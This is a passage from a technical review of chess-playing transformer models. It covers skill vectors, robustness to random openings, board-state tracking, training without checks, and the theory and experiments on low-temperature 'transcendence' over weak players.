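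Adding the vector restored half of the points the 16-layer model had lost, or about 55% of the drop in Elo. The vector is the same in every position, so it carries no information about where the pieces stand. The unedited model must therefore have represented the board well enough to play much better than it did.

The two networks' scores also fit the imitation explanation. They differ by 20 percentage points from normal openings but by only one point after random moves. Their scores should be similar if both are imitating the same sort of weak player, whereas if both were losing track of the board, the larger network, which tracks it more accurately, should have kept more of its lead. When Karvonen added the vector, the gap widened to 12 points.

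Subtracting the vector in games with normal openings lowered the 16-layer model to 11.9%, below its score after random moves. So a change in the level of play that the model imitates is enough to cause a drop this large, even in familiar positions. Illegal moves may account for a little of the drop. Karvonen required more than 98% of the edited models' moves to be legal, but at exactly 98%, more than half of all 40-move runs would contain an illegal move.

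The cause of the other half of the drop is uncertain. In the follow-up post *Manipulating Chess-GPT’s World Model*, Karvonen suggests that either the model may perform poorly in games so unlike its corpus, or the vector may be too crude to bring out all of the model's ability. If α is too small, the vector has no effect, and if it is too large, the model produces random characters. Karvonen also reported the result from the best setting tried, so 43.2% may be slightly too high.

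### The model trained on Stockfish games

Karvonen published random-opening results only for models trained on human games. In the discussion under the original post, a reader asked whether the model trained on Stockfish games was less robust to unfamiliar input. Karvonen replied that it had played 100 to 200 Elo points stronger in tests, but cautioned that the test opponent was Stockfish, which may favour a model trained on Stockfish's games. Karvonen also noted that the corpus included a small percentage of games between Stockfish and a program that moved at random, which Karvonen had added to try to make the model more robust. Karvonen had not studied the models' abilities in more depth.

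This model may give a different result. White in its corpus is always the same engine, rated 3200, so predicting White's moves never requires inferring whether White is a beginner. The model should therefore be unlikely to imitate weak play when it plays White after a random opening. But its corpus contains no weak play by White, so White's scattered pieces would differ more from its training data than from a Lichess model's. Running Karvonen's test on both models would show which effect is larger.

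The games against a random mover could also have affected the attacks by Balogh and Jelasity, who reused Karvonen's files. If the public files include those games, the Stockfish model was trained on some disordered positions. But the random mover played Black in those games and White in the attacks.

### Legal moves after random openings

Legal-move tests largely avoid the problem of imitation. Weak players on Lichess make bad moves, but every move in the corpus is legal, so imitating these players does not directly lead the model to make illegal moves.

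Balogh and Jelasity repeated their attacks on the Lichess-16M model with random warm-up moves instead of ten moves from its corpus. They used 1,000 random openings of each length. The table gives attack success rates after ordinary training.

| Opponent | 10 familiar moves | 20 random moves | 40 random moves | 60 random moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic search for illegal replies | about 39% | 66.7% | 78.5% | 86.4% |
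| Random moves | 10.7% | 24.4% | 36.0% | 49.5% |
| Model's least probable move | about 7% | 16.5% | 27.0% | 37.4% |
| Model's favourite move | 28.7% | 20.3% | 24.4% | 35.1% |
| Attack on the probe | about 6% | 8.0% | 14.8% | 24.5% |

The model's apparent resistance depended heavily on where the game began.

The opponent that plays the model's favourite moves succeeded less often at first. Most of its earlier successes were false endings, and a game that starts from a random position may look less like the games in which people resign. Balogh and Jelasity don't break down the model's failures in these later games by type.

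The columns differ in warm-up length as well as in how unfamiliar the positions are. A game with 60 warm-up moves is almost as long as the average Lichess game, and late positions may be harder to track however they arise. Warm-ups of 20, 40 and 60 familiar moves would separate the two effects, but Balogh and Jelasity report none. Length matters least in the comparison between 10 familiar moves and 20 random ones. Between those two warm-ups, the random opponent's success rate more than doubled and the search opponent's rose from 39% to 67%.

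Imitation of weak players could also contribute indirectly. If a random opening makes the model play worse, it will take longer to checkmate a random opponent and so have more chances to break a rule.

### Steering back to familiar play

Balogh and Jelasity suggest why models trained on large collections of purposeful games seem sounder than they are. Such a model puts most of its probability on a few good moves, so it answers even an odd move by White sensibly, and sensible moves tend to lead back to the kinds of position in its corpus. White's pieces may be scattered, but Black's are on normal squares, and the game often ends before it becomes very strange. A random warm-up removes this protection because it scatters Black's pieces too.

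The results agree with the hypothesis but don't test it directly. Failures would also increase after random openings if unfamiliar positions were hard for the model and it had no tendency to leave them. If the model does tend to return to familiar positions, its failure rate per move should fall as it gets further from the random opening, and its positions should come to resemble those in the corpus, but Balogh and Jelasity didn't measure either.

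The paper says the result applies to models trained on curated games in general, but its experiments covered only the Lichess models, so the Stockfish and Millionbase models may behave differently.

The Lichess model failed less often than Random-10M even when it started from positions resembling Random-10M's training data, so the results don't show that random games would have been better training for strange positions. Starting after 20 random moves, the Lichess model failed in 24.4% of games against random moves and 66.7% against the basic search. Random-10M, which started after ten random moves, failed in 67.3% and 97.2%, respectively.

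This could also be partly because the Lichess model chooses its own moves after the warm-up and can steer the game back to orderly play, while Random-10M keeps making moves that lead to further disorder. A fairer comparison would have a program choose every move at random for both sides and check what each model would have played at each point, so that neither model could make the game more familiar. No published study seems to have done this with next-token models trained on different corpora, but one has done something similar with networks that output the board.

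### Tracking the board through random games

In Walker and Lyons's random test games, a program chose every move, so the networks, which had trained on human games, did not influence the play. The earlier comparison of errors covered only their transformers, but they also trained three recurrent networks. A recurrent network carries a fixed-size summary of the game forward and updates it after each move, whereas a transformer can look back at every earlier move.

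The table gives results for the largest networks, which have 35 to 43 million parameters. A position again counts as correct only if all 75 labels are right. The random games have the same lengths as the human ones.

| Network | Correct positions, human games | Correct positions, random games | Games without any error, human | Games without any error, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 99.96% | 97.38% | 99.61% | 76.62% |
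| SLiCE | 99.95% | 96.60% | 98.97% | 73.59% |
| Mamba-3 | 99.99% | 99.03% | 99.76% | 89.38% |
| Gated DeltaNet | 99.96% | 98.71% | 99.60% | 82.07% |

The transformer gets 0.04% of positions wrong in human games and 2.62% in random ones, about 65 times the rate. It makes at least one error in almost a quarter of the random games, compared with one in 250 human games. The four networks would have seemed almost equally good if tested only on human games.

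The design of the network also affects its accuracy on unfamiliar games. Trained on the same human games at about 8 million parameters, the transformer got 39.1% of positions right in the random games and Gated DeltaNet got 88.4%. The training corpus is therefore not always the cause of poor accuracy in unfamiliar positions.

Errors build up during random games. When Walker and Lyons tested the largest transformer on full-length random games, which average 328 single moves, it got 99.99% of positions right in the first 20 steps, 89.75% between steps 80 and 100, and almost none between steps 400 and 420. Errors in the move counters explain only part of this, since the model got all 64 squares right in only 81% of positions overall.

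A transformer similar in size to Karvonen's networks, and trained on human games from the same website, can follow 20 random single moves almost perfectly. Losing track of the board is therefore a less likely cause of the sudden drop in playing strength in Karvonen's test. The comparison is imperfect, because Karvonen's networks never received the correct position during training. Errors grow steadily after the first 20 steps, which also fits the rising failure rates after 40 and 60 random moves.

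Random play is only one way to produce unfamiliar positions. Walker and Lyons note that adversarial games, or tests of castling, en passant captures and promotion, might reveal other weaknesses.

### Training on games without a check

Random openings change many things at once, whereas Marosi and Antal removed a single kind of position from a corpus of human games. They took rated Lichess games between players rated at least 1500 and kept only the 9.1% in which neither king was ever in check. These games averaged 43 moves, compared with 70 for the rest, and none of them can include a checkmate.

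They then tested the models at the first check in held-out games, which gave 1,704 positions. The model's training games contained no such positions, so they did not directly illustrate the rule that a player in check must end the check at once, by moving the king, capturing the attacker or blocking the line.

The table compares these models with ordinarily trained models of the same size, matched as closely as possible on how well they predict moves before the first check.

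| Parameters | Probability on legal replies: no checks in training | Ordinary training | Played move ranked first among legal replies: no checks in training | Ordinary training | Legal move preferred on both boards: no checks in training | Ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.7 million | 45.3% | 84.7% | 65.2% | 67.8% | 64.6% | 93.3% |
| 24 million | 47.7% | 88.7% | 66.1% | 71.0% | 69.7% | 96.0% |
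| 64 million | 50.7% | 90.8% | 66.6% | 71.1% | 74.9% | 97.2% |
| 163 million | 51.8% | 90.3% | 67.6% | 70.3% | 77.5% | 96.9% |

The models trained without checks put only about half of their probability on legal replies to a first check. Making the network 17 times larger raised that share by less than seven percentage points, so size did little to make up for the missing positions.

But when Marosi and Antal looked only at the legal replies, these models ranked the player's actual move first almost as often as ordinarily trained ones did. Choosing at random among the legal replies would match the player 29% of the time, and choosing the most common move in the corpus would match 40.5% of the time. Because this score leaves out illegal moves, it mostly measures how well a model identifies good replies, not how well it distinguishes legal moves from illegal ones.

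The last two columns report a more direct test of that knowledge. Marosi and Antal looked for pairs of positions in which the same piece stands on the same square and can make the same two quiet moves, A and B. Only A ends the check on one board, and only B ends it on the other. A model that ignored the board would prefer the same move both times and score zero, while one that guessed separately on each board would score 25%. The models trained without checks scored between 65% and 78%, and the larger ones did better. They must therefore have used the position to work out, at least in part, which move protects the king.

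This knowledge probably comes from how players treat their kings in games without checks. A king never steps onto an attacked square, and a pinned piece never leaves the line it blocks. In a related experiment, Marosi and Antal kept replies to check in the models' input but did not train the models to predict them. They then also withheld training on moves in positions where a player could expose the king. Their estimate of how much the model learned about check from the rest of the corpus fell by 63%, compared with 19% to 33% when they withheld random groups of positions instead.

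The models did not learn a single general rule about check. Marosi and Antal trained the smallest model on 3,072 examples of replies to a knight's check, which no piece can block. The probability it assigned to legal replies to such checks rose from 57% to 90%. In positions where blocking was the only legal reply, the probability fell from 39% to 35%, the same as after training on ordinary moves. Training on examples of blocking raised that figure to 89% but did not help with knight checks. Each result comes from a single run, and only 92 test positions required a block, but the differences are large.

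Adding the missing skill later took little training. When Marosi and Antal let models that had previously only read replies to check learn from them, the most advanced versions reached a 60% probability on legal replies with less than 1% of the tokens that a new model needed. The share is between 3% and 7.5% including the steps used to restart training. A model could therefore learn much more about checks from a corpus with a few of them than from a corpus with none.

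### A model that takes the position as input

All of these models have to work out the board from the moves, so it is hard to tell how much of their difficulty comes from tracking the pieces. In *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) studied a transformer that avoids this problem because its input is a written description of the current position. The model has 270 million parameters and was trained on more than 500 million positions to predict Stockfish's top move.

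Before training, the researchers removed every position that can arise only through promotion, such as one where White has three queens or where a player has two bishops on same-coloured squares. These positions made up about 0.4% of the data. The researchers then tested the model on these kinds of position and on stranger ones.

| Test positions | Legal moves | Same move as Stockfish's first choice |
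|---|---|---|
| Ordinary positions | 100% | 56.3% |
| Too many pieces of one type | 97.2% | 30.5% |
| Two bishops on squares of the same colour | 97.6% | 30.6% |
| Chess960 starting positions, with the back row shuffled | 96.5% | 22.7% |
| 2 to 4 rooks and 3 to 15 knights against a lone king | 90.2% | 2.0% |
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% |
| Puzzles of the removed kinds | 99.6% | 67.7% |

Legality fell much less than quality of play did. Some of the fall in the last column is due to the positions themselves, because an opening position may have several equally good moves, so a model can play well without matching Stockfish. Puzzles avoid this problem because they usually have one clearly best move, and the model did almost as well on unfamiliar kinds of puzzle as on familiar ones.

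The model made four illegal moves in the 1,000 unfamiliar puzzles, and all four moved a pinned piece. The board was in its input, so these errors came from applying a rule wrongly. This supports the earlier suggestion that some illegal moves by move-sequence models have the same cause. It also gives a rough idea of how many illegal moves a model can make even when it is given the board, though this model is not closely comparable to the others because it is so large and was trained on so many positions.

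Mészáros and colleagues also had the model play full games against five levels of Stockfish. In standard chess it finished between levels 2 and 3. In Chess960 it finished between levels 0 and 1, and its lead over level 0 shrank from about 340 rating points to about 120. The most likely cause is that the patterns it had learned for choosing good moves worked less well in the new positions. It can't have lost track of the board or learned to imitate weak players, because it was always given the position and trained only on Stockfish's preferred moves. The same problem may be part of why Karvonen's skill vector did not fully restore playing strength.

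## Why a low-temperature imitator can outplay its teachers

Next-token training teaches a model its players' mistakes along with their good moves, but the model can still play better than they do. Zhang and colleagues trained a model on games by Lichess players rated at most 1000, and it reached a rating near 1500 when it sampled at a temperature close to zero. They call it transcendence when a model scores better than every player in its corpus. Their theory explains how a change in sampling can have this effect.

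### The mixture and the reward

The theory starts from k players, whom Zhang and colleagues call experts whatever their strength. In position x, player i chooses move y with probability fᵢ(y|x). A player drawn at random from the group supplies each move in the corpus, so the moves follow the average of the players' probabilities, called the mixture:

f̄(y|x) = [f₁(y|x) + … + fₖ(y|x)] / k

A perfect imitator matches the mixture exactly, because any departure from it adds to the training error. The rest of the error is fixed and comes from the players' own unpredictability. Zhang and colleagues assume unlimited data and a model that can represent any function, so training can reduce the error to this fixed part.

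A reward r(x, y) measures how good move y is in position x, for example by the chance of winning after it. Averaging the reward over a player's moves and over a set of test positions gives the player's score, R(fᵢ). Transcendence means that

R(model) > the largest of R(f₁), …, R(fₖ)

To outplay its teachers, the model has to beat the best player's overall average, but it may still do worse than some player in a particular position. Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, calls beating the best human overall "strong" superhuman performance, and beating whichever human is best on each question "super-strong".

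### Why temperature 1 is not enough

Proposition 1 of the paper is that a perfect imitator sampled at temperature 1 can't beat its best player. The proof takes three steps:

1. In every position, the model's probability for each move is the average of the players' probabilities.
2. The expected reward in a position is the sum of each move's probability times its reward. The model's expected reward is therefore the average of the players' expected rewards.
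3. The same holds after averaging over the test positions, so R(f̄) = [R(f₁) + … + R(fₖ)] / k. An average can't exceed its largest member.

If three players find the good move 40%, 50% and 60% of the time, the model finds it 50% of the time.

The proof needs every player to contribute equally in every position. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, drop that assumption. They write g(i|x) for the probability that an example of position x comes from player i. For two players, a and b, with expected rewards rₐ(x) and r_b(x), transcendence at temperature 1 requires

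average over x of [rₐ(x) − r_b(x)] · [g(a|x) − g(b|x)] > 0

On average, positions must come more often from the player who handles them better. If both players contribute equally everywhere, the expression is zero, which agrees with Proposition 1. But a positive value doesn't guarantee transcendence. If player a is stronger and plays more games, the expression is positive, but the model is still a weighted average of the two players and can't beat a.

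Chess players specialise in this way, because they choose openings they know. A model could therefore play slightly better than the players it learned from, even at temperature 1.

### Voting for a move

Proposition 2 compares the best player with a greedy model, which always plays its most probable move and breaks ties at random. The greedy model outperforms the best player if and only if the model does so at every temperature below some threshold. As the temperature falls towards zero, the model's move probabilities approach those of the greedy model, so its expected reward approaches the greedy model's. If the greedy model's expected reward is strictly higher than the best player's, the model's must be higher too at a low enough temperature.

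Whether the model outplays its teachers then depends on whether the most probable move is good often enough. Zhang and colleagues compare the greedy model to a beginner in front of an auditorium full of 1000-rated players, who all shout out a move. The beginner plays the most common suggestion. A few players may overlook an attack on the queen, but the beginner loses the queen only if a move that ignores the attack is suggested more than any other.

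They describe this as a majority vote, but it's more precisely a plurality vote, since the winning move needs more votes than any other move but doesn't need more than half. List and Goodin (2001), in *Epistemic Democracy*, proved that a large enough group will almost certainly find the right option by plurality vote if each member votes independently and is more likely to choose the right option than any particular wrong one. If each voter has a 40% chance of choosing the right option and 35% and 25% chances of choosing two wrong ones, the right option wins outright 60.5% of the time with 51 voters and 96.5% of the time with 1,001.

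A perfect imitator is like a vote with unlimited voters, so the good move wins however small its lead. A real corpus has a limited number of games, so chance can reverse a small lead.

### Three players and their blunders

Suppose three players each find the good move half the time and otherwise make a blunder, which is different for each player. A model that imitates the three equally gives the good move a probability of 50% and each blunder 16.7%, so at temperature 1 it finds the good move as often as each player does. Sampling at temperature 0.5 squares these probabilities, giving 0.25 for the good move and 0.028 for each blunder, then rescales them to 75% and 8.3%. As the temperature approaches zero, the good move's probability approaches 100%.

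Now suppose all three players prefer the same blunder, playing it 60% of the time and the good move 40%. Lowering the temperature makes the model play the good move less often. Near zero, it almost always blunders, which makes it worse than any of the players it learned from.

A higher blunder rate alone doesn't stop a low temperature from selecting the good move. If three players each blunder 60% of the time, but each makes a different blunder, the mixture gives the good move 40% and each blunder 20%. A low temperature therefore selects the good move, even though every player prefers a blunder to it. The table gives the probability of the good move in all three cases.

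| Players' errors | τ = 1 | τ = 0.5 | τ = 0.25 | τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different blunders, 50% of the time | 50% | 75% | 96% | above 99.9% |
| Different blunders, 60% of the time | 40% | 57% | 84% | 99.7% |
| The same blunder, 60% of the time | 40% | 31% | 16% | 2% |

Larger groups have the same problem. *Generalizing Condorcet's Jury Theorem to Social Networks* (2025) includes the case of independent voters, where the accuracy of a plurality vote approaches 100% as the group grows if the correct option is the most probable, and zero if a wrong option is. Real players share some blunders. Opening traps, for example, work because many people of similar strength fall for the same natural-looking move.

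A model can still beat its players overall if they share blunders in only some positions. For example, say a good move earns 1 and a blunder 0. If the players make the same blunder 60% of the time in a fraction s of positions, and make different blunders half the time in the rest, each player scores 0.5 − 0.1s on average. The greedy model scores 1 − s, so it does better when s is below about 56%. The limit is lower if shared blunders tend to lose the game and the others do little harm.

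Voting can also fail when there are several good moves. If players choose each of two equally good moves 30% of the time and a blunder 40% of the time, they choose well 60% of the time, but the greedy model always plays the blunder.

A moderate temperature sometimes works when a very low one fails, and Proposition 2 doesn't rule this out. Suppose identical players choose between one good move and one blunder in every position. They find the good move 80% of the time in half of the positions and 45% of the time in the harder half, for an average of 62.5%. A model that imitates them at a temperature of 0.5 averages 67%, because the lower temperature raises the good move's probability in the easier positions more than it reduces it in the harder ones. Near zero, the model averages only about 50%, because it almost always blunders in the harder positions. *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change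 Course?* (Liu, 2026) shows that the accuracy of majority voting can also rise and then fall as the number of votes increases.

### Two specialists

Proposition 4 covers players who are each perfect in one kind of position and choose at random in the others. Suppose one player is perfect in attacks, the other is perfect in endgames, and every position has four legal moves. In an attack, the attacking specialist always finds the good move and the other player finds it 25% of the time. An equal mixture of the two gives the good move a probability of 62.5% and each of the other moves 12.5%. The same is true in endgames, with the roles reversed.

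If the two kinds of position are equally common, each player finds the good move 62.5% of the time overall, and so does the model at temperature 1. The model finds it 89% of the time at temperature 0.5 and almost always at temperatures near zero.

How low the temperature must be depends on the test positions. If 90% of them are attacks, the attacking specialist averages 92.5%, so the model scores lower than the specialist at temperature 0.5 and needs a lower temperature to beat it. If all of them are attacks, the specialist scores 100%, so the model can't beat it at any temperature.

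The proof requires players to move at random outside their specialty. If the endgame specialist instead always makes the same mistake when attacking, the good move and that mistake each have a probability of 50%, and greedy play does no better than picking between them at random. With two such players for every attacking specialist, greedy play chooses the mistake.

### Whether the players have to differ

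Zhang and colleagues describe diversity in the dataset as a necessary condition for transcendence. This diversity doesn't have to be among players, because their Proposition 3 requires only one player. That player chooses the best move with probability 1 − ρ and otherwise picks at random from all the moves, including the best one.

A greedy imitator can learn to play the best move even from a very poor player of this kind. With ρ = 0.9 and 30 legal moves, the player chooses the best move with probability 0.1 + 0.9/30, or 13%, and each other move with probability 3%. The player goes wrong 87% of the time, but the imitator always plays the best move because it is the most probable one.

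Temperature matters only if the moves played in a position vary. If everyone always plays the same move, their combined move distribution gives it 100% at every temperature. But variation isn't enough, even with many different players, because they may share a blunder that is more common than any good move. The errors must be spread out enough for good moves to be the most common choice in most of the positions that matter. Differences between players can spread them out, and so can one player's inconsistency.

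*Diverse Randomized Agents Vote to Win* (Jiang, Marcolino and colleagues, 2014) reaches a different result from Proposition 3 because it makes different assumptions about one player's errors. The paper studies voting among programs that play Go, and proves that copies of a single program keep choosing bad moves in a significant fraction of positions, however many copies vote. A team of many different programs, however, approaches perfect play. In the paper's model, a program has a fixed bias that sometimes ranks a bad move first, and all of its copies share that bias. The player in Proposition 3 has no bias and makes only random errors.

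A human player presumably has both fixed habits and random lapses. Sampling at low temperature can remove the lapses from a model that imitates one player, but removing that player's bad habits requires training on games by other players who don't share them.

Abreu and colleagues tested whether voting can correct errors that each expert makes consistently. They invented a large set of facts about fictional people and places and created simulated experts, each with a fixed set of right and wrong beliefs and with errors independent of the other experts' errors. A language model trained on text from 100 experts, each right about only 20% of the facts, answered more than 80% of questions correctly under greedy decoding. At temperature 1, its accuracy stayed close to that of the experts. With only one expert, lowering the temperature would not have corrected the errors, because the expert would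 have given the same wrong answer every time.

### The softmax formula

The usual rule for temperature, with its power of 1/τ, is the same as applying softmax to the logarithms of the probabilities, divided by τ. The formula in Zhang and colleagues' theory applies softmax to the probabilities themselves:

exp(q_y/τ) / Σ exp(q_z/τ)

Here q_y is the model's probability for move y, and the sum runs over all moves z. Because probabilities lie between 0 and 1, this formula flattens the distribution at ordinary temperatures. For the three players with different blunders, it gives the good move 32% at a temperature of 1, 39% at 0.5 and 90% at 0.1. The usual rule gives it 50%, 75% and above 99.9%. The formula also gives some probability to moves that nobody plays, since exp(0) = 1. If the position has 26 other legal moves that the players never choose, the good move's probability at temperature 1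 drops to about 5%.

The propositions hold under either formula because their proofs use only the limit as the temperature approaches zero, where both formulas select the most probable move. The threshold temperature, however, depends on the formula. In the same example, counting only the good move and the three blunders, the usual rule improves on the players at any temperature below 1, while the paper's formula does so only below about 0.3.

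The experiments probably used the usual rule, because Zhang and colleagues describe a temperature of 1 as the original distribution. The temperatures measured in the experiments therefore shouldn't be put into the theory's formula.

### Voting on characters

The theory treats a move as a single choice, but the chess model in the experiments writes moves one character at a time. Suppose one bishop move has a 40% probability and two knight moves have 30% each. A vote on whole moves selects the bishop move. Greedy decoding chooses the piece letter first, and N has a 60% probability to B's 40%, so it always plays one of the knight moves.

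The difference also exists at moderate temperatures. Squaring the probabilities of whole moves gives the bishop move 47%, while applying a temperature of 0.5 to each character gives it 31%. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, proved that sharpening each token separately generally differs from sharpening whole sequences. The single-token rule doesn't account for how probability is divided among the continuations. In a two-token example from *Sharpen Without Search* (2026), answers that begin with the less likely token get 31% of the probability from temperature sampling but 21% from sharpening whole answers.

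Voting by character avoids the split vote described earlier when the bishop move is a blunder and both knight moves are good, but it misses the bishop move when that is the only good one. A low-temperature chess model therefore only approximates a vote on moves.

### From positions to whole games

Transcendence is defined by the average reward over fixed test positions, whereas a rating depends on whole games, in which each move affects the positions that follow, so Proposition 1 doesn't automatically carry over to ratings. For example, suppose a puzzle requires two correct moves in a row. One player always finds only the first move, and another always finds only the second, so neither ever solves it. A model that imitated one of the two players, chosen at random for each move, would solve it a quarter of the time, even at temperature 1.

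A perfect imitator of game records would not gain this advantage. After a correct opening move, the record reveals which player the model is imitating, so the model misses the follow-up as that player would. In general, sampling at temperature 1 from a perfect model of complete games is like picking one player at random at the start and letting that player finish, provided that the opponent's moves give no further information about who is playing. The expected result is again an average of the players' results.

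Karvonen's skill probe suggests that real models infer something about the player from the game record. This could strengthen the effect of low temperature over a game. A model that avoids blunders early produces a record like a better player's in its corpus, and it may then predict better moves. The theory does not include this feedback.

### Positions that occur only once

The theory also assumes that every player has a probability for every move in every position, and that the model learns the average of those probabilities. But Zhang and colleagues note that most middlegame positions after about move 16 occur only once in their dataset. For each of these positions, the dataset contains one move by one player, so there are no other players' moves to average with it.

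If a position appeared only once in the corpus, a model that memorised the games would give the recorded move 100% probability, even if it was a blunder, and lowering the temperature would change nothing. For low-temperature sampling to act as a majority vote in the middlegame, the network has to combine evidence from different positions it treats as similar. If players usually move an attacked queen to safety, the network can learn to prefer such moves in positions that never occurred in training. This probably depends on board-state tracking, because the network has to recognise that the queen is under attack. The vote also requires blunders to vary across the positions the network groups together.

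To support this explanation, Zhang and colleagues mapped the model's activations in two dimensions, with similar activations close together. Games with similar winning chances tended to cluster. This suggests that the model relates different games to one another, but it doesn't show that the model's preferred move is the one most players would choose. A more direct test would be to ask many players of the relevant strength for a move in the same unfamiliar positions and compare their most common choice with the model's.

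Abreu and colleagues studied a harder version of the problem, in which no expert could answer the test questions because each required combining two facts known to different experts. After training on 80,000 examples that each combined facts known to a single expert, the model answered 34% of the new questions correctly, compared with 20% for a shortcut based on which answers commonly accompany a relation. Accuracy rose above 60% when the model wrote out the intermediate step. Chess may be easier in this respect, because a player can choose a reasonable move in a position that nobody has seen before. In both cases, the model's success depends on how well it generalises, and the voting argument assumes that it generalises well.

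## Experiments with models trained only on weak players

Zhang and colleagues tested their theory on three transformers, called ChessFormers, trained on Lichess games by players rated at most 1000, 1300 and 1500 respectively. At low temperature, the models capped at 1000 and 1300 played well above every player in their training data, but the model capped at 1500 did not. The experiment supports the prediction about temperature, though the reason the 1500-capped model failed is less clear.

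### Three models and their ratings

Each ChessFormer has 50 million parameters and reads PGN one character at a time. The game records include the moves and the result but not the players' ratings. According to the published settings, training ran for 100,000 steps of 125,000 characters each, a total of 12.5 billion characters. That is roughly 31 million games, assuming the same average length as in Karvonen's files. The ten months of Lichess data hold about a billion games, so if at least 3% of them fall under the lowest cap, no model had to train on the same game twice. Each cap is only an upper limit on rating, so the 1500 corpus also includes the games in the 1000 corpus.

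To compare a model with its cap, Zhang and colleagues needed opponents with known ratings on the Lichess scale. They rated the models in three steps:

1. Stockfish played several hundred games on Lichess at levels 1, 3 and 5, with a tenth of a second per move. Its opponents were three Maia bots, which are neural networks trained to imitate people of a given rating. The games gave Stockfish ratings of 1552 ± 45.2, 1842 ± 45.2 and 2142 ± 59.
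2. The ChessFormers played 100 games against each level, and Zhang and colleagues calculated a Glicko-2 rating from the 300 results. They repeated this at temperatures from 0.001 to 1.5.
3. On each turn, the model had five attempts to produce a legal move. If all five failed, it lost the game.

The Lichess ratings are the right ones here because the caps are also Lichess ratings. Frisoni and colleagues cite official estimates that put level 1 at about 1468 and level 5 at about 2204, but those are based on games between engines.

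| Highest rating in the corpus | Rating at temperature 0.001 | Rough 95% margin from 300 games | Gain over the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1000 | About 1450 to 1500 | ±55 | 450 to 500 |
| 1300 | About 1500 | ±55 | About 200 |
| 1500 | Not clearly above 1500 | ±55 | None detected |

Zhang and colleagues show each model's 95% interval on a graph and describe the ratings in round numbers, putting the 1000-capped model at around 1500 in one place and about 1450 in another. The margins in the table are a separate estimate of how precisely 300 games against these three opponents can determine a rating near 1500. Errors in Stockfish's ratings add to the uncertainty, but they would shift all three models' ratings in the same direction.

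The gains of the 1000-capped and 1300-capped models are much larger than any of these errors. For the 1500-capped model, a gain of 50 points could easily have gone unnoticed. The models exceeded their caps only at low temperatures, which agrees with the proof that a perfect imitator can't beat the best player it imitates at temperature 1.

### Where the gain comes from

A lower temperature could improve every move slightly or prevent a few serious mistakes. To find out which, Zhang and colleagues took 100 games that the 1000-capped model had played against Stockfish level 1 at a temperature of 0.001. The model made 38.2 moves per game on average, which gave 3,820 positions. In each position, they sampled 100 alternative moves at temperature 1 and used Stockfish to estimate the model's chance of winning after each. The gain in position x is

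gain(x) = average winning chance at the low temperature − average winning chance at temperature 1

Both averages start from the same position, so the difference comes only from the choice of move.

| Temperature | Average winning chance | Gain, in percentage points | Engine's top move | One of its top three | One of its top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.80% | 0 | 22.6% | 44.0% | 56.3% |
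| 0.75 | 38.79% | 0.99 ± 0.06 | 25.1% | 47.8% | 60.4% |
| 0.001 | 39.95% | 2.15 ± 0.17 | 29.6% | 54.3% | 66.9% |

Over 38 moves, a gain of 2.15 percentage points per move means the model avoids losing about 82 points of winning chance. Game results improve by less because Stockfish level 1 also makes mistakes, which can restore a losing player's chances.

Most positions change little, while some improve by more than five points. This pattern would follow if low temperature mainly prevents blunders, since many positions have several acceptable moves and a mistake does severe damage in only a few. In one example, White has pinned Black's rook against the queen, and every reply except moving the rook to e4 loses heavily. As the temperature falls, the model's probability concentrates on that move. Zhang and colleagues chose their examples from the extreme end of the distribution of gains, and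 they don't say what share of the total gain such positions account for.

Even at the lowest temperature, the model still plays like an amateur, picking the engine's first choice less than a third of the time. But it makes fewer bad mistakes, and the share of its moves outside the engine's top five falls from 44% to 33%.

This analysis covers only the 1000-capped model. The same measurement on the 1500-capped model would show whether low temperature also improves its moves. If it does, the model's failure to beat its cap can't be due to a lack of scattered errors to remove.

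### Entropy as a measure of diversity

Zhang and colleagues attribute the third model's failure to a less diverse corpus. They suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random errors, but that a 1500-rated player does not resemble a 2000-rated player in the same way. If so, voting would remove much of the gap between 1000-rated and 1500-rated players, but it would not raise 1500-rated players to 2000.

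They measure diversity by the entropy of the moves that people play in a given position. If a share p(y) of players choose move y, and the position has n legal moves, the normalised entropy is

H = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y) / log₂ n

It is 0 if everyone plays the same move and 1 if the players divide evenly among all the legal moves. For example, take a position with four legal moves and 100 recorded choices:

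| How the 100 players divide | Normalised entropy |
|---|---|
| 100, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| 97, 1, 1, 1 | 0.12 |
| 70, 30, 0, 0 | 0.44 |
| 70, 10, 10, 10 | 0.68 |
| 25, 25, 25, 25 | 1 |

Zhang and colleagues sampled a million games from each corpus and averaged the entropy over positions with more than 100 recorded moves. The average fell as the cap rose from 1000 to 1300 and again as it rose to 1500. The calculation uses only the game records, so the result doesn't depend on any model.

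The trend fits their explanation, but entropy is a poor measure of how much a vote would help. If the four moves in the example are equally good and the players divide evenly among them, entropy is at its maximum, but a low temperature gains nothing. If 70 players find the only good move, a low temperature raises its probability from 70% to nearly 100%. That benefit is the same whether the other 30 share one blunder or make three different ones, although the entropy is 0.44 with one blunder and 0.68 with three.

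Entropy also can't distinguish players who disagree with one another from players who are each inconsistent. A more direct measure would be the Stockfish value of the most common recorded move minus the average value of all the recorded moves.

Because most middlegame positions occur only once, the averages also leave out most of the middlegame, where serious blunders are probably more common. They cover openings, the start of the middlegame and some endgames. The three averages come from different sets of positions (2,681 for the lowest cap, 3,037 for the middle one and 3,169 for the highest), so part of the fall in entropy could come from the positions added at higher caps. Using only the positions common to all three corpora would remove this problem.

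In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues varied the experts' diversity directly. Five artificial experts each used a noisy copy of the correct rule to sort random points into ten classes. A simple model trained on 10,000 of their answers beat the best expert when the noise was high and the temperature was low. But the noise made the experts less accurate as well as more diverse, which also made them easier to beat.

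### A shared ceiling near 1500

All three ChessFormers seem to finish near 1500, so each model's gain is roughly 1500 minus its cap. The diversity explanation predicts that the gain shrinks as the cap rises, but gives no reason for the models to end at the same level. A simpler possibility is that these networks could not play much better than 1500 with the training they had.

A model copies some mistakes from its players and makes others, such as losing track of a piece or misjudging an unfamiliar position, because it has learned imperfectly. Sampling at a low temperature can remove copied mistakes if they are scattered, but it can't remove mistakes that the model makes consistently. As the players in the corpus become stronger, the model's own mistakes should account for more of its losses.

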